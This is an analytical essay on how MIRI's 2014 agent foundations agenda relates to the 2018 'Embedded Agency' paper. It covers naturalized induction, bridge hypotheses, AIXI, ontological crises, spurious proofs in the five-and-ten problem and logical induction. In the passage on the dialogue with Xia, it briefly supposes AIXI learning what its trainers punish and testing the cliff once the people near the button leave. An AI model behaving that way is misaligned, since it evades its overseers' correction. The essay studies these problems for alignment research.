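Nobody seems to have argued in print that the restatement changed the content and purpose of the research, so the case for this view has to be put together from the documents. The best evidence is subsystem alignment, which has no heading or labelled problem in the 2014 agenda. In its review of 2017, MIRI called "orienting toward the subsystem alignment problem at all" one of the year's more significant shifts in research. It traced the shift to discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor, and did not mention the agenda as a source. In the same review, MIRI describes its current programme as "an expanded version" of the agenda. That does not quite fit with its description of the change as a refactoring, because refactoring a program does not expand it.

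Three other differences support the same conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant largely merged three of the 2014 topics into robust delegation, gave no separate entry to five of the 2014 problems, and treated the research as an "intellectual puzzle" rather than an "instrumental strategy". Each change might be minor alone, but together they could affect what a new researcher chooses to work on. Keeping an AI system open to correction was one of three main challenges in 2014. The 2018 list includes it as one of several problems that any agent faces when it makes a more capable successor, and does not include domesticity.

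Agency may not have a central mystery. *We are confused about agency*, a later online essay, compares agency to biological life. Living things share some general principles, such as evolution, but rely on many different mechanisms, and no single discovery would explain them all. The essay argues that researchers should name specific confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. One commenter objected that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time in a similar way. The commenter thought the flaws in the current theory of rational choice suggest that a much better theory is waiting to be found.

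Neither of them was comparing the 2014 and 2018 documents, but their disagreement matters to the comparison. If agency resembles life in this respect, a list of loosely connected problems may describe it better than one central mystery. Demski and Garrabrant would then have added a doubtful theory of how the problems fit together, even if they left each problem unchanged.

The omissions are weaker evidence because Demski and Garrabrant called their paper an informal survey, so leaving out a problem does not show that MIRI had stopped caring about it. MIRI also said it turned to subsystem alignment in 2017, a year before "Embedded Agency" came out. If the research did change, the paper may have described the change without causing it.

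### What "agent foundations" refers to

Part of the disagreement comes from the name "Agent Foundations". As the title of MIRI's 2014 agenda, it covered all three headings. But MIRI did most of its work on reliable agent design, and Issawiki suggests that some people may therefore use the term for that heading alone. So "the same problems" can mean either the whole agenda or a little over half of it.

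| | Whole agenda | Reliable agent design only |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled problems in 2014 | 15 | 8 |
| Of these, problems with a related entry in the enlarged 2018 text | 10 | 8 |
| Open problems in the 2018 introduction with no counterpart in 2014 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In these figures, a problem has a counterpart if the 2014 text discusses the same subject, even without a label. They measure the overlap only roughly, because related entries may still be about different questions.

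Still, the apparent direction of the change depends on which meaning is chosen. The research kept everything in reliable agent design and also took in value learning, corrigibility, multi-level modeling and subsystem alignment, so it grew if reliable agent design alone is the baseline. Compared with the whole agenda, it gained one problem, and five others lost their separate entries.

Rice and Manheim later classified value learning differently from Demski and Garrabrant, who treat it as part of robust delegation. Rice and Manheim cite both documents for their list of topics in highly reliable agent design, which includes robust delegation and subsystem alignment. But their diagram of AI safety research shows value learning as a separate approach alongside reliable agent design. Under Demski and Garrabrant's scheme, value learning would belong to both approaches.

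Demski and Garrabrant cited the agenda by its title and full list of authors, so their claim of a refactoring should be judged against all fifteen problems. Bensinger was speaking only about reliable agent design, which covers eight of them. He could be right that embedding is common to those eight even if it explains little about the other seven.

### Four questions that divide the views

The repackaging view and the older-theme view are compatible. MIRI could have found a better way to present a theme that was already there, and its staff have said things that support both views. The two views differ mainly over how far the theme already unified the problems in 2014. The view that the substance changed conflicts with both on four points that readers can check against the texts.

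1. **Do the problems that appear in both documents still ask the same thing?** In 2014, for example, Soares and Fallenstein asked for four things under naturalized induction: a formal statement of the learning problem, the set of environments that could contain the agent, a way to favour simpler ones, and a way to score the agent. If the restatement still calls for all four, the repackaging view gains support. If some have gone, it matters whether researchers had solved them, replaced them or just stopped mentioning them.

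2. **Is robust delegation more than a new grouping?** If one could divide it back into its 2014 topics without losing any of the argument, Demski and Garrabrant only moved the problems around. The merger has more substance if it changes what would count as a solution, for instance by requiring one account of trust to cover both people who build an AI system and an AI system that builds its successor.

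3. **Is subsystem alignment new?** The absence of a heading in 2014 does not settle this, because Soares and Fallenstein could have described the same danger under another name. They did warn that a powerful search can find solutions its designers never imagined. The closer match to look for is a warning that the solution might itself be an agent with goals of its own.

4. **Did the new motive alter the case for the work?** Soares and Fallenstein argued that theoretical understanding would make it much easier to build aligned systems. If Demski and Garrabrant still relied on that argument, then curiosity changed how they introduced the research but not why anyone should fund it. If they relied on a different argument, some objections to the 2014 agenda may no longer apply, and the new argument may face objections of its own.

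## World-models: how naturalized induction became one item in a list

Naturalized induction is the easiest place to test the view that embedding was MIRI's theme all along. Rob Bensinger began writing about the problem a year before the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein listed it first among their fifteen problems, and Demski and Garrabrant still included it in 2018. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020) collects his five posts from December 2013 to March 2014, which drew heavily on arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

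### Cai and the bridge hypothesis

The opening post is about an imaginary reasoner called Cai, who sees colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is black, white or gray and fixed local rules determine how the shades change from one moment to the next. It takes each group of colours to represent the four tiles that touch its sides, to the south, west, north and east. It can't sense the corner tiles, so it has to infer their shades.

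| Moment | South | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Bensinger gave two explanations that fit all sixteen colours. One links tiles to colours in a simple way, with black always looking cyan, white yellow and gray magenta. The northern tile must then have turned from white to black and back, which requires complicated physical rules. Under these rules, neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.

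The other explanation has simple physics. Gray and white neighbours swap shades, and nothing else changes. The northern tile turned gray at moment 3, not black, but Cai sees gray as cyan when it comes from the north. This explanation also places an extra gray tile in the north-west corner at moment 4.

The two disagree about the western tile at moment 5. Both predict cyan in the south and north and magenta in the east. With the simple link, the western tile stays white and Cai sees yellow. With the simple physics, gray spreads from the corner to the western tile and Cai sees magenta.

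Cai therefore needs beliefs of two kinds, about the world and about how the world produces its sensations. Bensinger called beliefs of the second kind bridge hypotheses. A learner that puts no limit on their complexity can defend absurd theories, such as a universe consisting of one apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If it accepts only very simple bridges, it will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own sensations. A bridge that programmers fix in advance could turn out to be wrong, because they do not know the final laws of physics and the learner's hardware may change. Bensinger concluded that the learner has to test its bridge hypotheses against evidence, as it does its theories of physics.

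### A learner that leaves itself out

Cai's picture of itself as a single black tile is still far too simple, because one tile could not carry out Cai's reasoning. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, asked what goes wrong when a learner has no physical picture of its own reasoning. His example has two machines, an agent called Alice and an environment called Everett. Each has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape, and each bit one machine outputs appears on the other's input tape.

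Suppose Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last bit or reverses it. She writes 1 and reads 1. Only "always 1" and "copies" remain, at 50% each. If she wants to read 1s, she should keep writing 1, since both hypotheses predict that this will work. With a longer list of programs, Alice could do well against many more environments, and AIXI takes this idea to its limit.

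However, every hypothesis on such a list is about which bits Everett will send. None describes Everett erasing Alice's working tape or crushing her, though a real environment can do both. A volcano, for example, can destroy a robot physically, not just affect the data it receives. In Bensinger's terms, this omission makes Alice Cartesian. He proposed putting her inside Everett, and contrasted her position with that of "a physical agent embedded in a real environment". He was therefore already using the word "embedded" in February 2014, for the same contrast that Alexei and Emmy would later illustrate.

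Simply removing the distinction between minds and things would cause other mistakes. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, treated gravity as a character and represented falling as gravity moving another character. When Henry Ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too. Henry could be rescued by his friend Bill Bird, but gravity had no friends, so the program concluded that it drowned. Bensinger wanted a reasoner to keep sensations and physical objects separate but connect them with bridge hypotheses.

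A version of Cai that could do this would have a reason to protect itself. Suppose it wants as many gray tiles as possible and has learned that its perceptions depend on a sensor on its left side. It can work out that if the sensor broke, it would act on bad information and end up with fewer gray tiles. Its programmers would not have to foresee the danger and write a rule against it.

A follow-up post applied the argument to AIXI. Bensinger imagined AIXI dropping an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because every program it considers keeps producing observations forever. Adding programs that stop would not help much. Suppose one program fits everything AIXI has seen so far, and a copy has an extra ten-bit instruction to stop when the anvil lands. The copy starts with about a thousandth of the original's weight. Both predict the same observations until the anvil lands, so no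 evidence before then can change their relative weights.

Bensinger expected similar trouble with self-improvement. AIXI might learn a great deal about the computer it runs on without treating its own reasoning as something that happens there. In that case, it could not work out how changing the computer would affect its later choices. He thought more computing power would not remove this limitation, because the limitation comes from the kind of hypothesis AIXI considers.

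### Could a Cartesian agent learn better?

The last post, Bensinger (2014), *The Problem with AIXI*, is a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI who suggests ways to repair it. One is to attach a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's circuits. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports, but its formula would still assume that its future actions follow from an undamaged memory.

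Xia also suggests punishing AIXI a little whenever it approaches a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous. AIXI might also notice that the punishments come from people near a button, and test the cliff once those people leave.

The best objection came from a commenter on *Bridge Collapse*, V_V, who thought that Bensinger had treated two problems as one. A learner that has to find out by trial and error what is fatal can make a fatal mistake even if it fully understands that it is a physical object. V_V also argued that a learner will come to include itself in its model of the world if that best explains its experience, and pointed out that people start out as intuitive dualists but learn that drugs and head injuries affect thought. Another commenter, Cyan, added that small children would make anvil-type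 mistakes all the time if their parents did not stop them.

Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design might be necessary but not sufficient, since a learner also needs good data. He also conceded that his criticism would be ["very wrong"] if AIXI could start with no idea of death and eventually acquire one, though he did not think it could.

Three AIXI researchers also sent comments, which Bensinger posted anonymously. One argued that AIXI's list already covers most of what Bensinger said was missing. In this researcher's view, a broken arm amounts to an environment in which the command "left" has the effect of "right", and death to one that sends a black image and the lowest reward forever. Computer programs can describe both environments.

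This reply considerably weakens the anvil example. An agent that wants reward can avoid anvils without a concept of death, as long as it gives enough weight to the program in which rewards stop. The remaining dispute is about how programs should be weighted. AIXI favours short programs that produce its own stream of observations, and a sudden permanent blank makes such a program longer. Bensinger wanted a learner to favour simple worlds that happen to contain it. If anvils crush computers in such a world, the learner needs no special rule to predict that they will crush its own.

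That is a real difference, but Bensinger had no mathematics showing that his alternative would do better. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia complains that a call to be more naturalistic is a slogan and not an algorithm, and asks whether the proposal's vagueness might hide worse flaws. Bensinger's character agrees that this is a reasonable worry.

### Three gaps in Solomonoff's formula

MIRI's next step was to try to state the problem precisely. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, started from the way Solomonoff's setting allows one to score a predictor. MIRI released the paper on 22 January 2015, according to its announcement, *New report* (2015), a few weeks after the agenda, which refers readers to it for details. The total score of a predictor *A* is

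$$\mathrm{SI}(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle} \, S_M(A)$$

Here *M* is a program that prints bits, ⟨*M*⟩ is its length and *S*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) measures how well *A* predicts its output. For each bit, *A* receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit *M* printed. With natural logarithms, giving the correct bit a probability of 80% scores about −0.22, 10% scores about −2.3, and 100% scores 0.

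Soares found that every part of the formula needs replacing when the agent is inside its environment. The sum should no longer run over all programs, because almost none of them contain the agent. But nobody had satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain, or "embed", an algorithm. The set of programs should also include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be. Physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, so Soares did not want to build in today's theories, which could also turn out to be wrong.

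The measure of success, *S*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*), is just as troublesome, because an agent in the world can affect what it will see, while Alice can only predict. The agent could build better sensors or make its surroundings more predictable, for instance by sitting in the dark. Soares asked whether either should raise its score. The weights 2<sup>−⟨*M*⟩</sup> also need a counterpart that favours simpler realities, and it is not obvious how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality".

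He illustrated the difficulty with a game. An agent can take one prize from a box of ten with an easy action, P. A harder action, X, breaks the box open and wins all ten, but working out how to do X takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If two agents both choose X, one running on efficient hardware and the other on hardware that overheats, the first wins ten prizes and the second wins none. The environment programs that AIXI considers cannot distinguish these cases, because they receive only the message "X" and no information about how the agent computed it.

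Soares also explained why a smaller, computable version of Solomonoff's predictor does not solve the problem. If the predictor considers only programs that take at most *t* steps per turn, running them all takes it more than *t* steps. Any world that contains the predictor therefore takes more than *t* steps per turn to simulate, so the predictor does not consider such a world and assigns its own existence a probability of zero. Soares wrote that reasoning about a world larger than oneself is inherent to naturalized induction.

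In his posts, Bensinger mostly objected that the learner is missing from its model of the world, and he insisted that this problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Soares also gave equal weight to the fact that the world does not fit inside the learner. Demski and Garrabrant's chapter on world-models opens with this problem of fitting the world inside the learner.

### Finding diamonds in a model of the world

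The most popular comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, by the reader jimrandomh, suggested a different repair, which was to give an agent goals about its model of the world instead of its stream of observations. The agent could then find itself in the model, and only the problem of defining the goals would remain. The 2014 agenda treats part of that problem as one about world-models and calls it ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things that a model or a goal refers to, such as atoms, money or people.

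Soares agreed that goals defined in terms of observations were inadequate. An agent rewarded for smiling faces on its video input could put a photograph of one in front of the camera. Judging such an agent requires looking at what happened in the world. But in Hutter's framework, the history of the world consists of a program and a record of actions and observations, and it is not clear where to look in these for happy people.

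To separate this difficulty from questions about what people value, Soares chose a goal that seems objective, which is to create as much diamond as possible. The score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But calculating it from an arbitrary program requires finding the part that represents carbon atoms, and that part might not be labelled "carbon".

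The task becomes harder if the goal and the model divide up the world differently. An atomic model may contain something close to the atoms in the goal, but a quantum-mechanical model will contain patterns that correspond to atoms only roughly, with many doubtful cases. Soares thought that any detailed and accurate model of a world with diamonds must contain something that corresponds to atoms, but he had no reliable method of finding it. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked for such a method and asked which types of world-model would make the search possible.

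Demski and Garrabrant discussed the subject under the heading of ontological crises. The name comes from Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", which all these authors cited. The change of name shifts the emphasis. Soares needed to find diamonds so that an outside judge could score the agent, whereas an ontological crisis happens to the agent itself.

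Demski and Garrabrant were also more hopeful about one part of the problem, because everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, the kind with tables and chairs. This is why people can keep their values when physicists revise their account of matter. The diamond goal is fragile partly because Soares defined it in terms of atoms. A goal defined at a higher level could survive a change in physics, although Demski and Garrabrant noted in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes.

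Multi-level world-models changed more than ontology identification did. In 2014, the problem belonged to value learning and arose from a difficulty with training data. Suppose people teach a system what is good by labelling examples. If the labels refer to the system's model of the world, they may stop making sense when the model changes. If they refer to what the system observes, it must first work out which objects the observations come from. Soares and Fallenstein thought that in either case the system would probably need better ways to build multi-level models from its sense data.

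Four years later, the main reason for multi-level models was the agent's size. An embedded agent is too small to use its most detailed model for everything, so it has to know when a rougher one is good enough and when to switch. The models may contradict each other. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that this may be harmless, since high-level models are only approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revision. Ontological crises still connected the problem to values, but an agent would now need multi-level models even if nobody were trying to teach it anything. This reason fits a general theory of agents better, but it makes the problem's use in alignment less obvious.

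### Seven problems in 2018

Demski and Garrabrant's full chapter on embedded world-models lists seven problems: realizability, logical uncertainty, high-level models, multi-level models, ontological crises, naturalized induction and anthropic reasoning. Naturalized induction gets a few short paragraphs near the end. There, Demski and Garrabrant explain that AIXI's environment has a slot for the agent, and describe an alternative in which the agent separately maintains its knowledge of itself, its hypotheses about the universe and a bridge between them. The alternative is Bensinger's, and they cite his 2013 post.

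Demski and Garrabrant doubted whether this was "the right structure at all", and it was not how they imagined babies learning. They also borrowed an objection from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Each hypothesis about the universe would be a "view from nowhere", his phrase for a description of the world from no particular position in it, and they found this a strange starting point for an agent that is always somewhere. They proposed no alternative. Their doubts are reasonable, but they do not show that a learner could do without bridges. Cai's two explanations differ in how the tiles produce colours, and any method that compares theories of the tiles with observed colours has to account for this difference.

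Soares and Fallenstein had asked for four things, and the chapter keeps only the general aim of describing how an embedded agent learns. Demski and Garrabrant did not ask for the other three: the set of environments that contain a given algorithm, a way to favour the simpler environments, and a way to score the agent. They also did not report that anyone had supplied them.

A likely reason is that Demski and Garrabrant wanted a different sort of answer than Soares did. Soares was trying to define a test that someone could apply to an agent from outside, using a list of possible worlds that was sure to include the real one. Demski and Garrabrant started from the agent's own position, in which the real world is not among its hypotheses, and wanted a theory of rational belief that would serve such an agent as well as Bayesian theory serves a dualistic one.

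The difference is clearer in their responses to Orseau and Ring's "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", which defined an agent's intelligence from the point of view of a designer who chooses which agent to put into the world. Soares objected that the designer needs prior beliefs about the environment, which the theory does not provide. Demski and Garrabrant objected to the designer itself, writing that embedded agents cannot step outside the universe "to think about how to think". A similar objection could apply to Soares's own plan for a scoring formula.

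The change is therefore more than a new label, but the concerns are old. In a comment on the series that Bensinger recommended to readers, Yudkowsky listed what he thought naturalized induction covered, including a prior over universes, finding processes like oneself in them, using a map smaller than the territory, reasoning about both physical laws and high-level objects, and modifying oneself when one is made of parts. In another comment, under *Bridge Collapse*, he described these issues as central to stable self-modification, which Demski and Garrabrant later placed under robust delegation.

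Soares also expected a theory of naturalized induction to cover anthropic reasoning, explaining how the fact that a reasoner exists should affect its beliefs. All seven subjects on the 2018 list therefore appear in some form in the work of 2013 to 2015. Naturalized induction became less prominent largely because its parts got their own names, and the old name came to refer to the narrower problem of fitting the learner into its world-model.

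The older-theme view is right about world-models. It explains the agenda as a whole less well, because a common theme in the world-models research does little to explain where corrigibility or value learning came from.

### "Naturalized" and "embedded"

"Embedded" and "naturalized" were close to synonyms in 2015. Soares used "embedded" for the agent and "naturalized" for the problems it faces. Bensinger's word, "naturalized", also carried the philosophical idea that the mind can be explained in physical terms, and it suited a series of posts about what a reasoner should believe about itself.

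"Embedded" describes the agent's situation, whatever the agent believes. A robot running an approximation of AIXI would be part of the physical world even though its reasoning left this out. The word also makes Emmy's difficulties easier to see. Yudkowsky derived them from "naturalized" with some effort, but "embedded" is the more natural heading for problems about decisions and successors as well as learning.

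It also shifts attention towards the agent's limits. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the online version of the chapter, accepts that a useful theory may describe something impossible to build, as Shannon's did for chess. It objects to AIXI because AIXI's size lets it avoid problems that a smaller agent has to solve, and these problems differ in kind from the problem of approximating AIXI. Bensinger had argued much the same about AIXI's Cartesian hypotheses.

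The older name, "naturalized induction", remained in use for the narrower problem. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), a podcast on AI safety research, Vanessa Kosoy discussed "infra-Bayesian physicalism", a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel had published in late 2021. The episode has a segment on how the theory helps with naturalized induction and another on bridge rules.

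## Counterfactuals and logical uncertainty: the same problems after new results

Naturalized induction shrank because its parts were given their own names, while decision theory and logical uncertainty changed in other ways. Decision theory kept its heading in 2018 but got a new leading example. Logical uncertainty had a heading and two labelled problems in 2014. In 2018 it became one item under world-models, two years after MIRI researchers published a major result about it.

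### Two prisoners and two banknotes

The 2014 agenda illustrated its decision problems with the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents run the same program, and each has to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, one of the agenda's supporting papers, used these payoffs for the first agent:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
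|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent following causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, judges an action by what it would physically cause. Neither agent can affect the other, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. If the other agent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* points and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is always one point better. But the agents run the same program and will make the same choice, so they can only get 2 points each or 1 point each. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that the agent should cooperate. Many decision theorists disagree, arguing that defecting scores higher whatever the other agent does.

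The agenda's problem of logical counterfactuals generalizes this case. The problem is to work out what else would be different if a fixed program returned something other than what it does return. An exact copy would obviously change too, but Soares and Fallenstein also asked about a copy written in another programming language, and about an agent that does the same thing only 98% of the time. Even a 90% match makes cooperating the better choice, since cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. This calculation takes the 90% as given, and nobody had a general method for getting such a figure from the source code of two programs.

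Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant left the same question open. They suggested that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies and that this control should fall off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they could not say how. Their first example, however, was the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The problem involves no copy or predictor, and nobody disputes that the agent should take the $10. The difficulty arises entirely because the agent is part of the world it reasons about and so can know its own behaviour.

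Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. A common way to evaluate the other option is to calculate probabilities on the condition that it takes the $10:

$$P(\text{gets } \$10 \mid \text{takes } \$10) = \frac{P(\text{gets } \$10 \text{ and takes } \$10)}{P(\text{takes } \$10)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

The result is undefined, so the agent cannot work out what it is missing.

### How a valid proof leads to the $5

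An agent that relies on logical proof gets an answer, but it can be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, a universe and an agent. The universe program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program has the source code of both and spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

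One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. To see why it does not, let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Two facts about logic matter here. An if-statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so one with a false first half counts as true whatever follows. The other fact is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P*. With □ standing for "is provable", the theorem reads

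$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a proof of *P* exists.
2. With enough time, the agent finds it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is an if-statement with a false first half, and it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
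6. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5, because they depend only on the source code. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove *P*.
7. A proof of *P* therefore exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and *P* is true, but *P* is true only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, an online post, reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", even though a proof that one will do something is a poor reason to do it. Searching for longer does not help, since it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

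Löb's original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point. Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Agents that can write proofs about one another can use it to reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The 2014 agenda had already reported that agents with access to each other's source code could cooperate in this way without becoming exploitable, and Critch's theorem extended this line of work to more realistic agents.

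### An example older than the agenda

The five-and-ten problem was at least five years old when "Embedded Agency" appeared. In March 2012 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), posted *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* on Less Wrong. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes an action if the proof shows that action is best. A malicious proof searcher can supply a proof that is valid but spurious. Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first noticing this kind of problem.

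In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein worked out which agents are vulnerable to spurious proofs. A maximizer is vulnerable because it has to compare all its actions, including the ones it will not take, and spurious proofs are about those. A satisficer, which takes any action it can prove is good enough, is safe because it needs a proof only about the action it takes, and a conditional about that action has a true antecedent. The agent Fallenstein called a meliorizer has a fallback option and abandons it only for something provably better. It is also vulnerable, because it has to compare its choice with a fallback that it then rejects.

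The agent in "Embedded Agency" is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback, and Demski and Garrabrant cite Fallenstein's note. Fallenstein also co-wrote the 2014 agenda, so the example was available when that agenda was written.

The same error appears in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with different numbers. There, a procedure has to say what a program should do when the program can answer High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but always answers Low. Since the program never answers Med, every statement that begins "if it answers Med" is provable, including "if it answers Med, the payoff is 3." If the procedure happens to consider Med first, it recommends Med, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein wondered what it could mean to ask what would happen if this program chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

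The decision theory problem is nearly the same in both documents, though "Embedded Agency" gives more prominence to an old example. One substantive difference is that the agenda asked for a procedure that starts from a description of the agent and its environment, so whoever runs it is outside that environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that anyone who sets up a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the environment has to make that division itself, and it cannot observe how the world depends on its choice.

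Soares's plan for scoring a learner had faced a similar objection. In both cases, Demski and Garrabrant replaced a question about an outside judge with one about the agent's own reasoning. They admitted that there might be no correct counterfactuals, but pointed out that intelligent agents do somehow make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein had expressed the same doubt in their supporting paper, saying it was unclear whether their questions about contradictory suppositions were meaningful.

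### Repairs

A better-written agent could make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant conceded that they had "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the reward for finding a proof. A more even-handed agent could search for proofs that compare the two bills, starting with short ones, and act on the first it finds. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because there is a short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if someone rewrote the universe program in a more complicated but equivalent form, that proof would get longer while the spurious proof would stay about the same length, and the agent might find the spurious one first.

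Adding some uncertainty removes the 0/0 but may replace it with a bad number. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* and "Embedded Agency" use the same illustration. An agent is almost certain to take one action and would take another only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the second action, it is probably damaged, so it expects things to go badly. It may then avoid the second action even when that action is better, although taking it would not cause the damage.

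Soares and Fallenstein had a repair for one special case. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first option that it can prove leads to that outcome. Suppose the procedure is evaluating its own choice and could prove that it would never choose some option. It could then also prove that this option leads to the best outcome, so it would choose the option, contradicting the first proof. Spurious proofs of this kind therefore cannot exist if the axioms are consistent. Soares and Fallenstein credited the argument to a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. However, the procedure depends on whether a proof exists, which no computer can determine in general. They accepted this because they wanted to define a good choice, not write a usable program.

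Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related trick, a form of ε-exploration, for agents that learn from experience. Whenever the agent is too sure of its next action, it takes a different one. It then tries every action occasionally and learns what happens.

An unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. Suppose an agent applies to be a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. The employer may overlook a rare random theft but would not hire a guard whose settled policy was to steal. An agent that learns from its random thefts may conclude that stealing pays.

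### Logical uncertainty in 2014

An agent that doesn't yet know what its own program will return has a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory cannot represent. The 2014 agenda illustrated this with a box that has one input chute, two output chutes and a complicated machine inside. Someone may be unsure where a ball will come out because they don't know which machine is in the box, and probability theory allows for that. But it rules out the uncertainty of someone who knows every part of the machine and still can't work out where the ball will go because the motion is too complicated.

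The problem comes from the rule that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into two. The first, *impossible possibilities*, was how a limited reasoner could approximate a probability distribution over complete theories, meaning consistent assignments of "true" or "false" to every sentence. They suggested letting the reasoner consider any assignment that looks consistent so far and discard it once it finds a contradiction. The second, *logical priors*, was which probabilities such a reasoner should start with. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive prior in 2013, but Will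 Sawin and Demski showed that year that no computer could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that part of the difficulty was that nobody knew which properties a good prior should have or which were possible.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to model logical uncertainty. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every share, and that price is the probability it gives the sentence. If it gives a sentence a probability of 75%, anyone can buy or sell that share for 75 cents. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. By day *n*, for example, it might have published everything provable in at most *n* characters. The reasoner should price sentences accurately well before their proofs arrive.

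Traders try to profit from bad prices. A trader is a method that looks at the day and the history of prices and decides what to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, which means that the time they need to produce the strategy for day *n* must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The paper then defines what it means for a trader to exploit the market. It considers the set

$$\left\{ \mathbb{W}\left(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\right) \;\middle|\; n \in \mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W} \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

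*T*<sub>*i*</sub>(ℙ) is the trade on day *i* at the market's prices, including the cash paid or received, so the sum is everything the trader holds after *n* days. *D*<sub>*n*</sub> is the list of theorems published by day *n*. 𝕎 is a "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the published theorems. The set contains every value the trader's holdings could plausibly have, on any day. A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit.

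For example, if a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. Say the proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and the published theorems don't yet rule out that the shares are worthless, so $4.50 is the most it ever risks losing. On day 10 it has ten shares that cost $5 and are certainly worth $10. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and the profit keeps growing.

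Traders can also profit without knowing whether any particular sentence is true. Suppose mathematicians can prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploit the market. It weakens an older standard from the Dutch book argument, that a rational person's probabilities should never let a bookmaker offer them a set of bets on which they are sure to lose. Only someone who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs could meet the older standard, since a bookmaker who had proved one more theorem could beat anyone else.

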